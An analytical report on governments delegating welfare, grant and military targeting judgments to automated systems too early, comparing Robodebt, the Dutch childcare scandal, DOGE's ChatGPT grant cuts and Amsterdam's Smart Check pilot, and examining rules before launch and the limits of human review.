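After Robodebt had begun, the Australian government weakened welfare recipients' legal position with a 2016 law that removed an effective six-year limit on court action to recover their debts. The Royal Commission saw no reason to treat them differently from other debtors and recommended restoring the limit. It also recommended publishing the tribunal's first-level rulings on welfare cases that raise important legal questions. Without publication, a recipient can prove that income averaging is unlawful and still not help the next person who gets the same kind of bill.

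### What research on adoption explains

Researchers have studied in some depth why public bodies adopt AI, but adopting AI is not the same as delegating judgments to it too early. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) screened 213 papers for *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, kept 43 and asked 21 experts to check the result. They identified 13 technological, organisational and environmental challenges, such as poor data, weak governance and disagreements between people and AI about a decision.

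To explain why such problems persist, they use a theory by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in which organisations grow alike because laws and funding rules force some changes, professional norms encourage others, and uncertainty leads organisations to copy what others seem to be doing well. Of these three pressures, copying is the most likely to produce premature delegation. An agency that cannot judge a system may treat its use elsewhere as evidence that it works. A city that takes over another government's contract is copying in this way. If ten agencies adopt a system because the others have, they may have run only one test among them, or none.

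Researchers also tend to count some habits that might prevent harm as obstacles. Nikiforova and colleagues list risk-averse thinking among the barriers to responsible adoption. Risk aversion can delay a useful system for years, but a little more of it at Human Services would have helped.

Governments with more institutional capacity seem to adopt more AI. *From Vision to Validation* (2025), which builds an index of AI adoption for the Gulf states, reports that earlier research links trained staff, support from leaders and a clear legal framework to more use of AI. Xavier argues that results in government depend more on organisation than on the quality of the model. So a government can have strong safeguards and still use a lot of AI, although the plan to use AI may come first and give the government more reason to write rules.

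High capacity can both raise adoption and lower premature adoption. For example, an agency with engineers, lawyers and money for trials might test ten AI systems and launch the eight that pass, while an agency with none of these launches two untested. A survey of adoption would count four times as many systems at the first agency, although only the second delegated prematurely.

Support from leaders is harder to interpret. The leaders of Human Services fully supported Robodebt, but the scheme lacked a leader willing to hear that it did not work. A survey question about support would not measure that willingness.

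Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, comes closer to the kinds of judgment at issue here. He compares 30 uses of AI by federal, state and city governments and separates systems that control people, for instance by detecting violations, from those that support a service. He argues that money, technology and policy area do not by themselves explain which kind a government uses, and that the level of government also matters. His conclusion that the federal government mostly uses AI for control is shaky, because only five of his ten federal examples are control systems, and one of those five sorts mail. He also classifies systems by purpose, so his classification cannot show whether anyone tested them before use.

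### The four cases compared

The table marks a condition as present or absent only where the evidence supports that label, and as "unknown" where the public record is inconclusive.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | US grants and contracts | US strike on Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings booked before testing | Present | Present | Unknown | Absent |
| Deadline too short for manual work | Present | Unknown | Present | Unknown |
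| Over-responsive senior officials | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Weak or ignored legal advice | Present | Present | Unknown | Unknown |
| Expert staff lost beforehand | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Present |
| Purchase that bypassed review | Absent | Unknown | Present | Unknown |
| People affected could not easily fight back | Present | Present | Absent | Present |

Some of these marks are debatable. The Dutch officials are marked as not over-responsive because they took a harder line than two of their ministers wanted. The head of the humanities endowment objected before giving way to DOGE, and the military's commanders objected in writing. The endowment still had its experts, but DOGE ignored them. At Veterans Affairs, the cancellation tool ran on a model the department already had under contract, so there was no new purchase to review. Grant recipients are marked as able to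 fight back because scholarly societies sued and won, although an individual scholar had no one to appeal to.

None of the seven conditions is clearly present in all four cases. The most common, that the people affected could not easily fight back, is probably a poor predictor. Benefit claimants have little power almost everywhere, and Australian claimants had hardly more under the old process, when an officer read every file. The condition may better explain how long a bad system lasts than why an agency launches it.

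Robodebt meets five of the conditions, more than any other case. That may be because Human Services was the worst-run of the agencies, or because the Royal Commission had so many documents to work from. Five of the nine unknowns would probably disappear if the Pentagon published its inquiry into Minab and if DOGE's records at Veterans Affairs became public.

Looser definitions would make the conditions look more universal. If "lost" experts included those an agency bypassed, Robodebt and the US grants would also qualify. If "savings" included any output target that ignored errors, all four cases would probably fit, since DOGE wanted cancellations and Hegseth wanted speed. But many agencies have such targets and still test their software, so a condition this broad would predict very little.

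All four cases do share a narrower pattern, in which someone inside the government objected without changing the decision. At Human Services, managers kept the objection from ministers. In the Netherlands, the department chose a harsher rule than its own lawyer had recommended. DOGE and Hegseth heard the objections and overrode them. So the over-responsiveness that Holmes emphasised is only one reason a warning can fail. But this pattern looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because inquiries search for ignored warnings, while nobody records the objections that officials rightly dismissed about systems that went on to work.

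Several conditions may also be consequences of early delegation. Poor legal advice helped start Robodebt, but the scheme then led to more of it, because its lawyers had a record to defend. Mulgan points out that officials who were new to the question, such as those standing in over the summer of 2016–17, saw at once that the department needed independent advice. Macdonald reports that some public servants who felt silenced over Robodebt left the service, so the loss of staff followed the scheme. In the Netherlands, the agreement that required the tax authority to recover €25 million a year dates from 2013, when officials had already been enforcing the all-or-nothing rule for years. The agreement may have helped keep the rule in place, but it cannot have caused the rule.

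The city that turned down the secretive vendor faced much the same sales pressure and lack of information as cities that bought from such vendors. The main difference was that its reviewer had the power to refuse. One refusal is weak evidence, but it suggests that pressure to buy matters less than whether anyone can stop the purchase.

### Cost, vendors and timing

A simpler explanation, that governments were short of money and automation was cheap, accounts for much of the demand for Robodebt and for the Dutch coalition's wish to recover more benefits while cutting the tax authority's budget. It does not explain why governments skipped the tests, because an untested system is a bad way to save. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, Robodebt's online service failed so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. A department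 that cared only about money would have wanted to know this before the launch. Cost pressure can also keep AI out. Employees of several cities told Johnson and colleagues about systems they had rejected as too expensive. Cost also explains little about Minab, where nobody was choosing targets to save money.

Vendor influence explains some purchases better than it explains the four cases. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives strongly shaped how cities saw the benefits and harms of AI, and that some vendors gave basic information about their systems only when asked. Palantir has an obvious interest in the spread of Maven. But Robodebt began with officials in a compliance branch, and DOGE's staff wrote their own prompts, so neither scheme needed a vendor's salesman, though one might have made either worse.

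Governments may also have delegated when they did because the technology had just become available. The Dutch case fits this explanation well, since the tax authority adopted its risk model two years after new computer systems let it check more claims before payment. Robodebt fits badly, because computers could have averaged people's incomes decades earlier. The endowment case does too. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years when Fox used it, and the endowment's own staff could have used it but rated the grants themselves.

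Official adoption of AI differs widely between places with access to the same tools, which suggests that availability is not the main cause. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* puts adoption at 19% in the EU, 32% in the United States, 36% in the United Kingdom and just over 50% in South Africa, though the comparison is rough because the mix of jobs among respondents may explain part of the difference. New technology makes delegation possible and probably explains why so much of it has happened since 2010, but it does not explain why one department tests a tool and another does not.

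### How beliefs and culture combine

Ideology and institutional culture can each contribute to early delegation. A belief that many claimants cheat, for instance, gives an agency a goal and a number by which to judge success. Where managers punish bad news, staff then avoid tests that would cast doubt on that number, even if nobody forbids them. They soften results, leave drafts unfinished or do not ask questions. Several respondents told the Australian Public Service Commission that their workplaces were hostile to critical analysis and that colleagues saw criticism as delaying the government's policy.

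If this account is right, a strong belief should do less harm in an agency that tolerates objections. Social Services' early resistance to Robodebt is some support for this. But tolerance inside one department helps little if another department controls what ministers read.

The belief can also come from officials. In the Netherlands, tax officials suspected parents of fraud, and their organisation then failed to give more lenient ministers the evidence that would have helped them change the policy.

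In the US cases, ideology removed the test more directly. DOGE distrusted civil servants and Hegseth saw lawyers and reviewers as obstacles, so they overruled or dismissed the people who might have objected, and no culture of silence was needed. Lost staff and short deadlines look like institutional conditions, but here they resulted partly from political decisions, so simply counting conditions would understate the influence of ideology.

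Dates help separate institutional weaknesses from the effects of a government's beliefs, because a weakness that predates a government cannot result from its beliefs. The military's target database was decades old when Hegseth arrived, and the Dutch cabinet refused a hardship clause nine years before the tax authority adopted its risk model. But the president who set DOGE's 30-day deadline had been in office for five weeks.

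## What held systems back before they did harm?

When a government drops a system before using it, few traces remain because there are no lawsuits over it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to collect such cases. It lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 systems in detail and interviewed 23 people.

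| When the system ended | Number |
|---|---|
| During investigation or development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| Through a ban or moratorium, apparently before use | 18 |
| After launch | 31 |

Many of the 18 bans concerned facial recognition, and Redden and colleagues warn that some of the police forces may already have tried it. Leaving the bans aside, public bodies dropped 12 of 43 systems (28%) before launch. The true share is probably higher, because systems that agencies reject in meetings don't make the news. The study also didn't count the systems that stayed in use, so it can't show how likely agencies are to end a bad one.

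Officials' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations, more than any other factor. Criticism from campaigners contributed to 26, critical reporting to 24, and legal action, including bans passed by nine city councils, to 19. Officials can have doubts before launch only if somebody looks for faults. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside experts to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing program it was trying out, and their review helped persuade the state to stop using it.

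### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam looked for faults more thoroughly than any government in the four main cases. The city gave its code, and later its test results, to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which made the project public in unusual detail. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is their account of the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics.

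Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a risk model to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

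The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. The model used 15 features, such as a person's total assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator and was not automatically rejected.

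The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. In response, the city used fewer features and left out age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to end the experiment. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

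### Which errors should be equal?

The city wanted the model to treat groups fairly, which required choosing a measure of fairness. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

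The third row is the product of the first two (0.530 × 0.333 ≈ 0.177). The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second row, because flags on them were more often mistaken, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other rows. The city chose the third row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Making that row equal for both groups makes other rows less equal. The figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. To bring the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7% with the same share of wrong flags, the model would have to flag only 41% of non-Dutch applicants, and its flags on Dutch applicants would still be wrong more often than those on non-Dutch applicants. When groups differ in the share of cases that merit investigation, an imperfect model can't treat them equally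 on every measure. The difference may partly reflect bias, since the city admitted that its staff's labels were subjective.

### What the tests found

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

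The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

To correct the model, the team gave non-Western applicants whose files merited investigation less weight in training and gave their Western counterparts more. It did the reverse for applicants whose files didn't merit investigation. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

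From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at identifying who needed investigating. The bias had reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be flagged by mistake, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also harder on parents, which the city had not checked.

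The model flagged too many people because staff had labelled more than half of its training files as worth investigating, whereas in ordinary screening they flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that half the files and 7% of new applicants truly needed investigating, and that nothing else differed. The odds behind a score of 0.56 would then shrink to (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096, so the model would have been sending people with that score to investigators on a probability of about 9%. Raising the threshold would have fixed the excess, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but it would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

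Some of that bias may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 1,600 applicants, half of them women, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that big in nearly one pilot in five. The city's result was a good reason not to expand, but it was too little evidence to say which group the model would disadvantage in the long run.

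It is unclear how much the model decided during those three months. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government systems, an enforcement employee checks the application after the algorithm. These accounts are consistent if the model chose whom to investigate and employees then decided what was wrong. In that case, the pilot delegated one judgment to the model for a short time and a limited number of people, some of whom were investigated when they should not have been.

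### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the national government less than three years earlier, so he had reason to expect that criticism. The city also had little money to lose. It estimated that it had spent about €535,000, including Deloitte's contract, and it gave up projected savings of €2.4 million a year. By contrast, Human Services had already committed to savings of more than a billion dollars when Robodebt's pilot went badly.

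All the city's approvals and consultations had favoured going ahead, except the Participation Council's. The city stopped the model because it ran a test that the model could fail, and the results went to a politician who expected consequences for ignoring them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the aim was to "see if it was going to work". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the failure as a sign that following the usual advice on responsible AI does not make a system fair. That is true, but the same advice included the tests that exposed the problem.

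After stopping the system, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### Australia and Britain after their scandals

Services Australia, which took over from the department that ran Robodebt, has been cautious about AI. In October 2025 its officials told a Senate committee that its machine-learning trials were "a long, long way from being able to deploy", according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. One model looked for signs of identity theft and another for suspicious claims for disaster relief. A third searched the backlog of potential debts for cases likely to end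 in no debt, which make up about 7% of the total.

The third model does nearly the opposite of Robodebt. If it wrongly picks out a case, an employee opens the file and finds that there may be a debt. If it misses one, an innocent person waits longer, which is unpleasant but no worse than before. A person makes the decision in both cases. In Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*, the welfare advocate Tom Studans asked which characteristics the model relied on. His question is fair because Centrelink, the agency's welfare arm, built a model in 2014 to find demographic traits associated with overpayment and later discontinued it.

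The agency's official statements mostly match the testimony. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* promises that the agency does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* (2025) adds that its trials use no systems with live customer data. That is hard to reconcile with the debt pilot, because a spokesperson told Information Age (*Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts*) that staff could act on the prioritised debts "right away". The agency may have meant that the model worked on a copy of the backlog.

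A promise about AI would not have prevented Robodebt, because Robodebt applied fixed rules. It also does not cover the system that now decides how much home care older Australians receive.

That system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, belongs to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. An assessor asks an older person a long series of questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to set the person's funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based. Assessors could once overrule it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove this power, within a year of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. The change took effect on 1 November 2025.

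Kathy Eagar, an aged care researcher, gave a Senate inquiry an example in which a one-point difference in the functional score could mean A$41,000 in funding for one person and A$80,000 for another with otherwise identical needs (Weisenberger, 2026, *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*).

Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong. The department cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied in October 2026 that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), but he did not test the results himself. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials admitted they had neither audited the final algorithm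 nor consulted anyone on it. The tool combines 11 separately validated questionnaires, each with its own error rate. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that these errors compound and that no studies show how well the result predicts the services people need.

Correction is also weak. Weisenberger counts 834 formal challenges since the launch, nearly five times the previous rate, and only 13% of the completed reviews changed the result. That percentage is little evidence of accuracy if the reviewers, like the assessors, cannot substitute their own judgment for the algorithm's. The legal basis is firmer than Robodebt's was, because the law itself gives assessors no authority to replace the result. The aged care system therefore passes the legal test but fails the other two.

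The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. One called for plain explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules, and the other called for a body to audit such decisions. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the Ombudsman's report.

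Pressure on the government had been growing for months. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the things undermining the programme's purpose. In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore human override, which the governing Labor Party opposed. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister then promised his own solution. A review route for exceptional cases is expected to open in January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation.

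The Labor government that set up the Robodebt inquiry removed a safeguard against the same kind of error while the inquiry's findings were still recent. It seems to have drawn a lesson about debts, or about AI, more than about untested rules. The department's stated reason was that aged care funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently.

Britain has gone further than Services Australia in using machine-learning models. In November 2026 its welfare department was live-testing one that selects claims for staff to review. Because the test involves real claimants, its risk depends on whether payments continue during a review. The results are more useful as evidence if staff also review a random sample of the other claims.

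### Do rules before launch stop anything?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the most direct rule. It requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a system in one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. Departments have stricter duties at higher levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The directive covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as learned models, so it would have applied to a Canadian system like Robodebt.

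Impact assessments come at the right time, but no clear example is known of one stopping a system. Redden and colleagues do not mention them in their categories of reasons for cancelling systems. This is only weak evidence against the Canadian directive, which had barely taken effect when they did most of their research. Under the directive, as under the US memo on hiring, each department assesses its own system, which is a weakness.

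Registers list the systems a government uses. They may help indirectly, because Redden and colleagues found that journalists were often the first to reveal a system's existence. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the Dutch register before the pilot, and the entry listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach. The pilot, rather than the register, then revealed Smart Check's bias. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Canada's federal register that describes it as making systems visible without giving anyone a way to contest them.

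US federal guidance shows how quickly a government can weaken such rules. In March 2024 the Biden administration's memo M-24-10 told agencies to test AI that affects people's rights or safety, notify those people, and offer human review and appeal. Agencies that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system or obtain an extension or waiver. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, which gave agencies another year to comply. Gaikwad and colleagues write that the new memo kept inventories, appeal and human oversight but removed the duties to notify people and let them opt out.

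The older memo was still formally in force in March 2025, when DOGE had ChatGPT screen the humanities grants, although its categories probably did not cover grants to scholars. A president can replace such a memo without Congress, and both versions let an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements. Compliance is also poor. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records, done before either memo, that could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. The 2025 inventory lacked risk information for most high-impact systems.

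The EU's AI Act is much harder to undo, because no single government can repeal it. It treats AI that helps public authorities assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, risk management, human oversight and registration. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest. Older systems that public authorities already use have until 2030. The duties are too new to have a record of stopping systems, and the proposal shows that politicians can postpone them even if they would not repeal the Act.

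| Rule | Covers fixed rules like Robodebt's? | Evidence that it stopped a system | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes | No clear example | The cabinet's Treasury Board |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Yes, in principle | None in Amsterdam's case | The national government |
| US memos | No | No clear example | The president's budget office |
| EU AI Act | No, if people wrote all the rules | Too early to tell | The EU's legislators together |

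The EU Act and the US memos would therefore not cover Robodebt or the Australian aged care algorithm, and both leave out military targeting.

### The case for moving early

The alternative to a flawed automated system may be a queue, not the sound official that critics of early automation tend to compare it with. In October 2025 about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days. An older person who falls at home during that wait will not appear in any count of the algorithm's errors. Services Australia's *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) puts the agency's workload at 468.5 million claims in 2023–24, and no government will hire enough people to read that many files.

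Delay also helps thieves, because customers' accounts stay exposed while an agency spends two years evaluating a detector. Services Australia described criminals who sent millions of text messages with malicious links to steal customers' details and redirect their payments. The officials whom the software would replace also make mistakes, as Amsterdam found when it tested them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the journalists why we hold AI systems "to a higher standard than human agents". He thinks a good system can only come from trial and error, and that somebody has to bear the consequences of the errors.

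Amsterdam's experience supports him in one respect. The corrected model did well on old applications but failed on new ones, so more desk testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Agencies do have to try systems on current cases, and they should start early.

Agencies can test a system without letting it decide any cases. An agency with 100,000 cases waiting can have staff judge 1,000 of them at random without seeing the system's answers, then compare the two sets of judgments. If the system is wrong in 10% of the sample, its true error rate is very likely between 8% and 12%. But a group that makes up 5% of claimants would have only about 50 people in the sample, and the margin of error for that group would be about eight points either way, so it takes longer to find out whether the system is fair to small groups. This is a reason to run a longer trial, which is cheap while officials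 still make the decisions. Amsterdam's whole project cost less than three months of its projected savings.

An agency can also shorten a queue by automating only the decisions that favour the claimant. Software approves the clear cases, and staff handle the rest. The state loses some money to wrongly approved claims, but nobody loses a benefit because of an untested rule. Services Australia's search for cases with no debt works on the same principle.

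Trials are least practical when money must go out at once, for example after a flood. A government can then pay first and check a sample later, provided it does not reclaim the money as harshly as the Dutch tax authority did.

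## Did human review catch the errors?

Agencies that launch a system without a trial usually promise that a person will check its output. The Department of Veterans Affairs said that experts reviewed each contract several times, Services Australia says that people make the final decisions, and US commanders approve the strikes that Maven suggests. This check catches errors only if the reviewer has time to look at the case, information from outside the system, authority to reject the output, and no reason to fear doing so.

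All four conditions have to be present at once. An official with a full file and enough time to read it cannot help a claimant if managers have told staff to accept the software's figure. An official with the power to reject a score has no basis for doing so if the file contains only the score.

### What the reviewers saw and did

To save money, Human Services stopped having compliance officers read each file under Robodebt, so nobody checked most of the debts calculated from averaged income against a payslip. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, said the staff who still handled cases had to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing. The manual step that Alan Tudge added in 2017 might have caught a mistyped date, but it couldn't make a debt lawful when the method used to calculate it was unlawful.

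In the Netherlands, a civil servant reviewed each high-scoring application but was not told why it had scored high. An official who knew that a low income or foreign citizenship had raised the score could have given the score less weight. Instead, officials could only search the file for something wrong, and under the all-or-nothing rule almost any gap in the paperwork counted against the applicant.

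A review of this kind tends to confirm flags whether or not they are right. Suppose a model flags 100 families, of whom 10 are committing fraud, and 60% of the honest families have lost a receipt or forgotten a signature. The official finds fault with all 10 dishonest families and 54 of the 90 honest ones. The department can report that its staff confirmed 64% of the flags, although only 10% of those families were committing fraud.

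In the humanities case, McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox and Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. A reviewer without expertise could have rejected some of the answers. ChatGPT connected a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concerts with DEI because it would share "valuable cultural heritage", and a medical humanities minor at Georgetown University because it would improve students' well-being.

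Lack of time is a poor excuse, even though the two men had other small agencies to deal with. Fox put about 1,160 descriptions through ChatGPT. At five minutes each, reading them would have taken 97 hours, or a little over a week for two people. Almost three weeks passed between the men's first meeting with the agency and the cancellations. They could spare any grant, the agency held the full applications, and the White House was not pressing them. All they lacked was a wish to find mistakes, because they were looking for grants to cancel.

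| Reviewer | Time | Information | Authority to disagree | Safe to disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt compliance staff | Unknown | Sometimes | Little | Doubtful |
| Dutch officials with flagged files | Unknown | No reasons for the score | Limited by the all-or-nothing rule | Unknown |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | Probably enough | Available but unread | Full | Apparently |
| McDonald, the acting chairman | Cut short by DOGE | Did not know ChatGPT was involved | None in practice | Doubtful |

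The Minab strike is missing from the table because the public record does not show who checked the site or for how long.

### When people follow wrong advice

Each of these reviewers lacked the motivation to find errors or the means to correct them, so the cases cannot show how well a reviewer with both would do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were most likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to attend to at once.

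But automation bias does not always appear. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no automation bias in either experiment. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

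Following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence, and it can make an even-handed system discriminatory. Suppose software wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in each of two groups. Reviewers who expect cheating from one group clear 20% of the wrong flags in that group and 60% in the other. Then 8% of honest claimants in the distrusted group still face a false accusation, compared with 4% in the other. An agency that tracked only how often its reviewers overruled the software might mistake this for independent judgment. The Dutch tax officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" would have been poor protection against a biased score.

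Officers in training may resist bad advice better than other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tested in May 2025, with 702 people from nine countries who took the same test in 2022. Everyone in the 2022 group was 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and was labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

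In the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill, the researchers estimate that cadets switched about 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, and the public about 18%. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and sorting pictures of aircraft is very different from approving hundreds of real targets in a day.

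Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than deference, but that figure is probably too high. They analysed about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. Distrust can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

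People may find it harder to reject advice from language models because the models give reasons. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and uses this to justify having several AI agents audit one another. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often officials accept wrong advice from a chatbot. The West Point test does not measure this either, because its AI only named the aircraft without giving reasons. Fluent explanations also do not persuade everyone, since the acting chairman was unconvinced by several of ChatGPT's one-sentence reasons for the humanities grants.

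### Can reviewers make decisions worse?

Most governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which mostly means that officials can override the system, understand how it works and weigh other information.

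Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect human review to work. An agency can get round a restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone sign the output. Officials who have discretion often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police officers believed matches from a live facial recognition system were right three times as often as they were. Explaining a system's recommendations does not reliably help either. In some experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. People still relied too much on automated output despite training and explicit instructions to verify it.

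Well-meaning reviewers can do harm if they overturn too many correct results. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors but wrongly overturn a share w of its correct results, the error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors and overturn 5% of the correct results. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, review lowers the error rate only slightly, to 0.05 + 0.045 = 9.5%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, review raises the error rate to about 7.3%.

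More reliable software can also make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more errors of this kind when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official who has seen 200 correct results in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

But Green's evidence does not justify giving up on reviewers. He mentions an exception himself in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who use an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate overrode many of its errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examines decisions made with erroneous scores, notes that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on a system, while having to answer to others for one's decisions reduces it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes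 that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Agencies can probably make review better or worse where they control those things, and DOGE made it worse with its 30-day deadline.

### Who gets the blame

Automation bias is a mistake by the person using the system, but in some of the main cases managers had already decided how staff would treat its output. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction for armed forces, where staff can make errors without being biased if procedures require them to trust an AI too much. They also think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the real issue was how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, more careful checking by officers would have made little difference.

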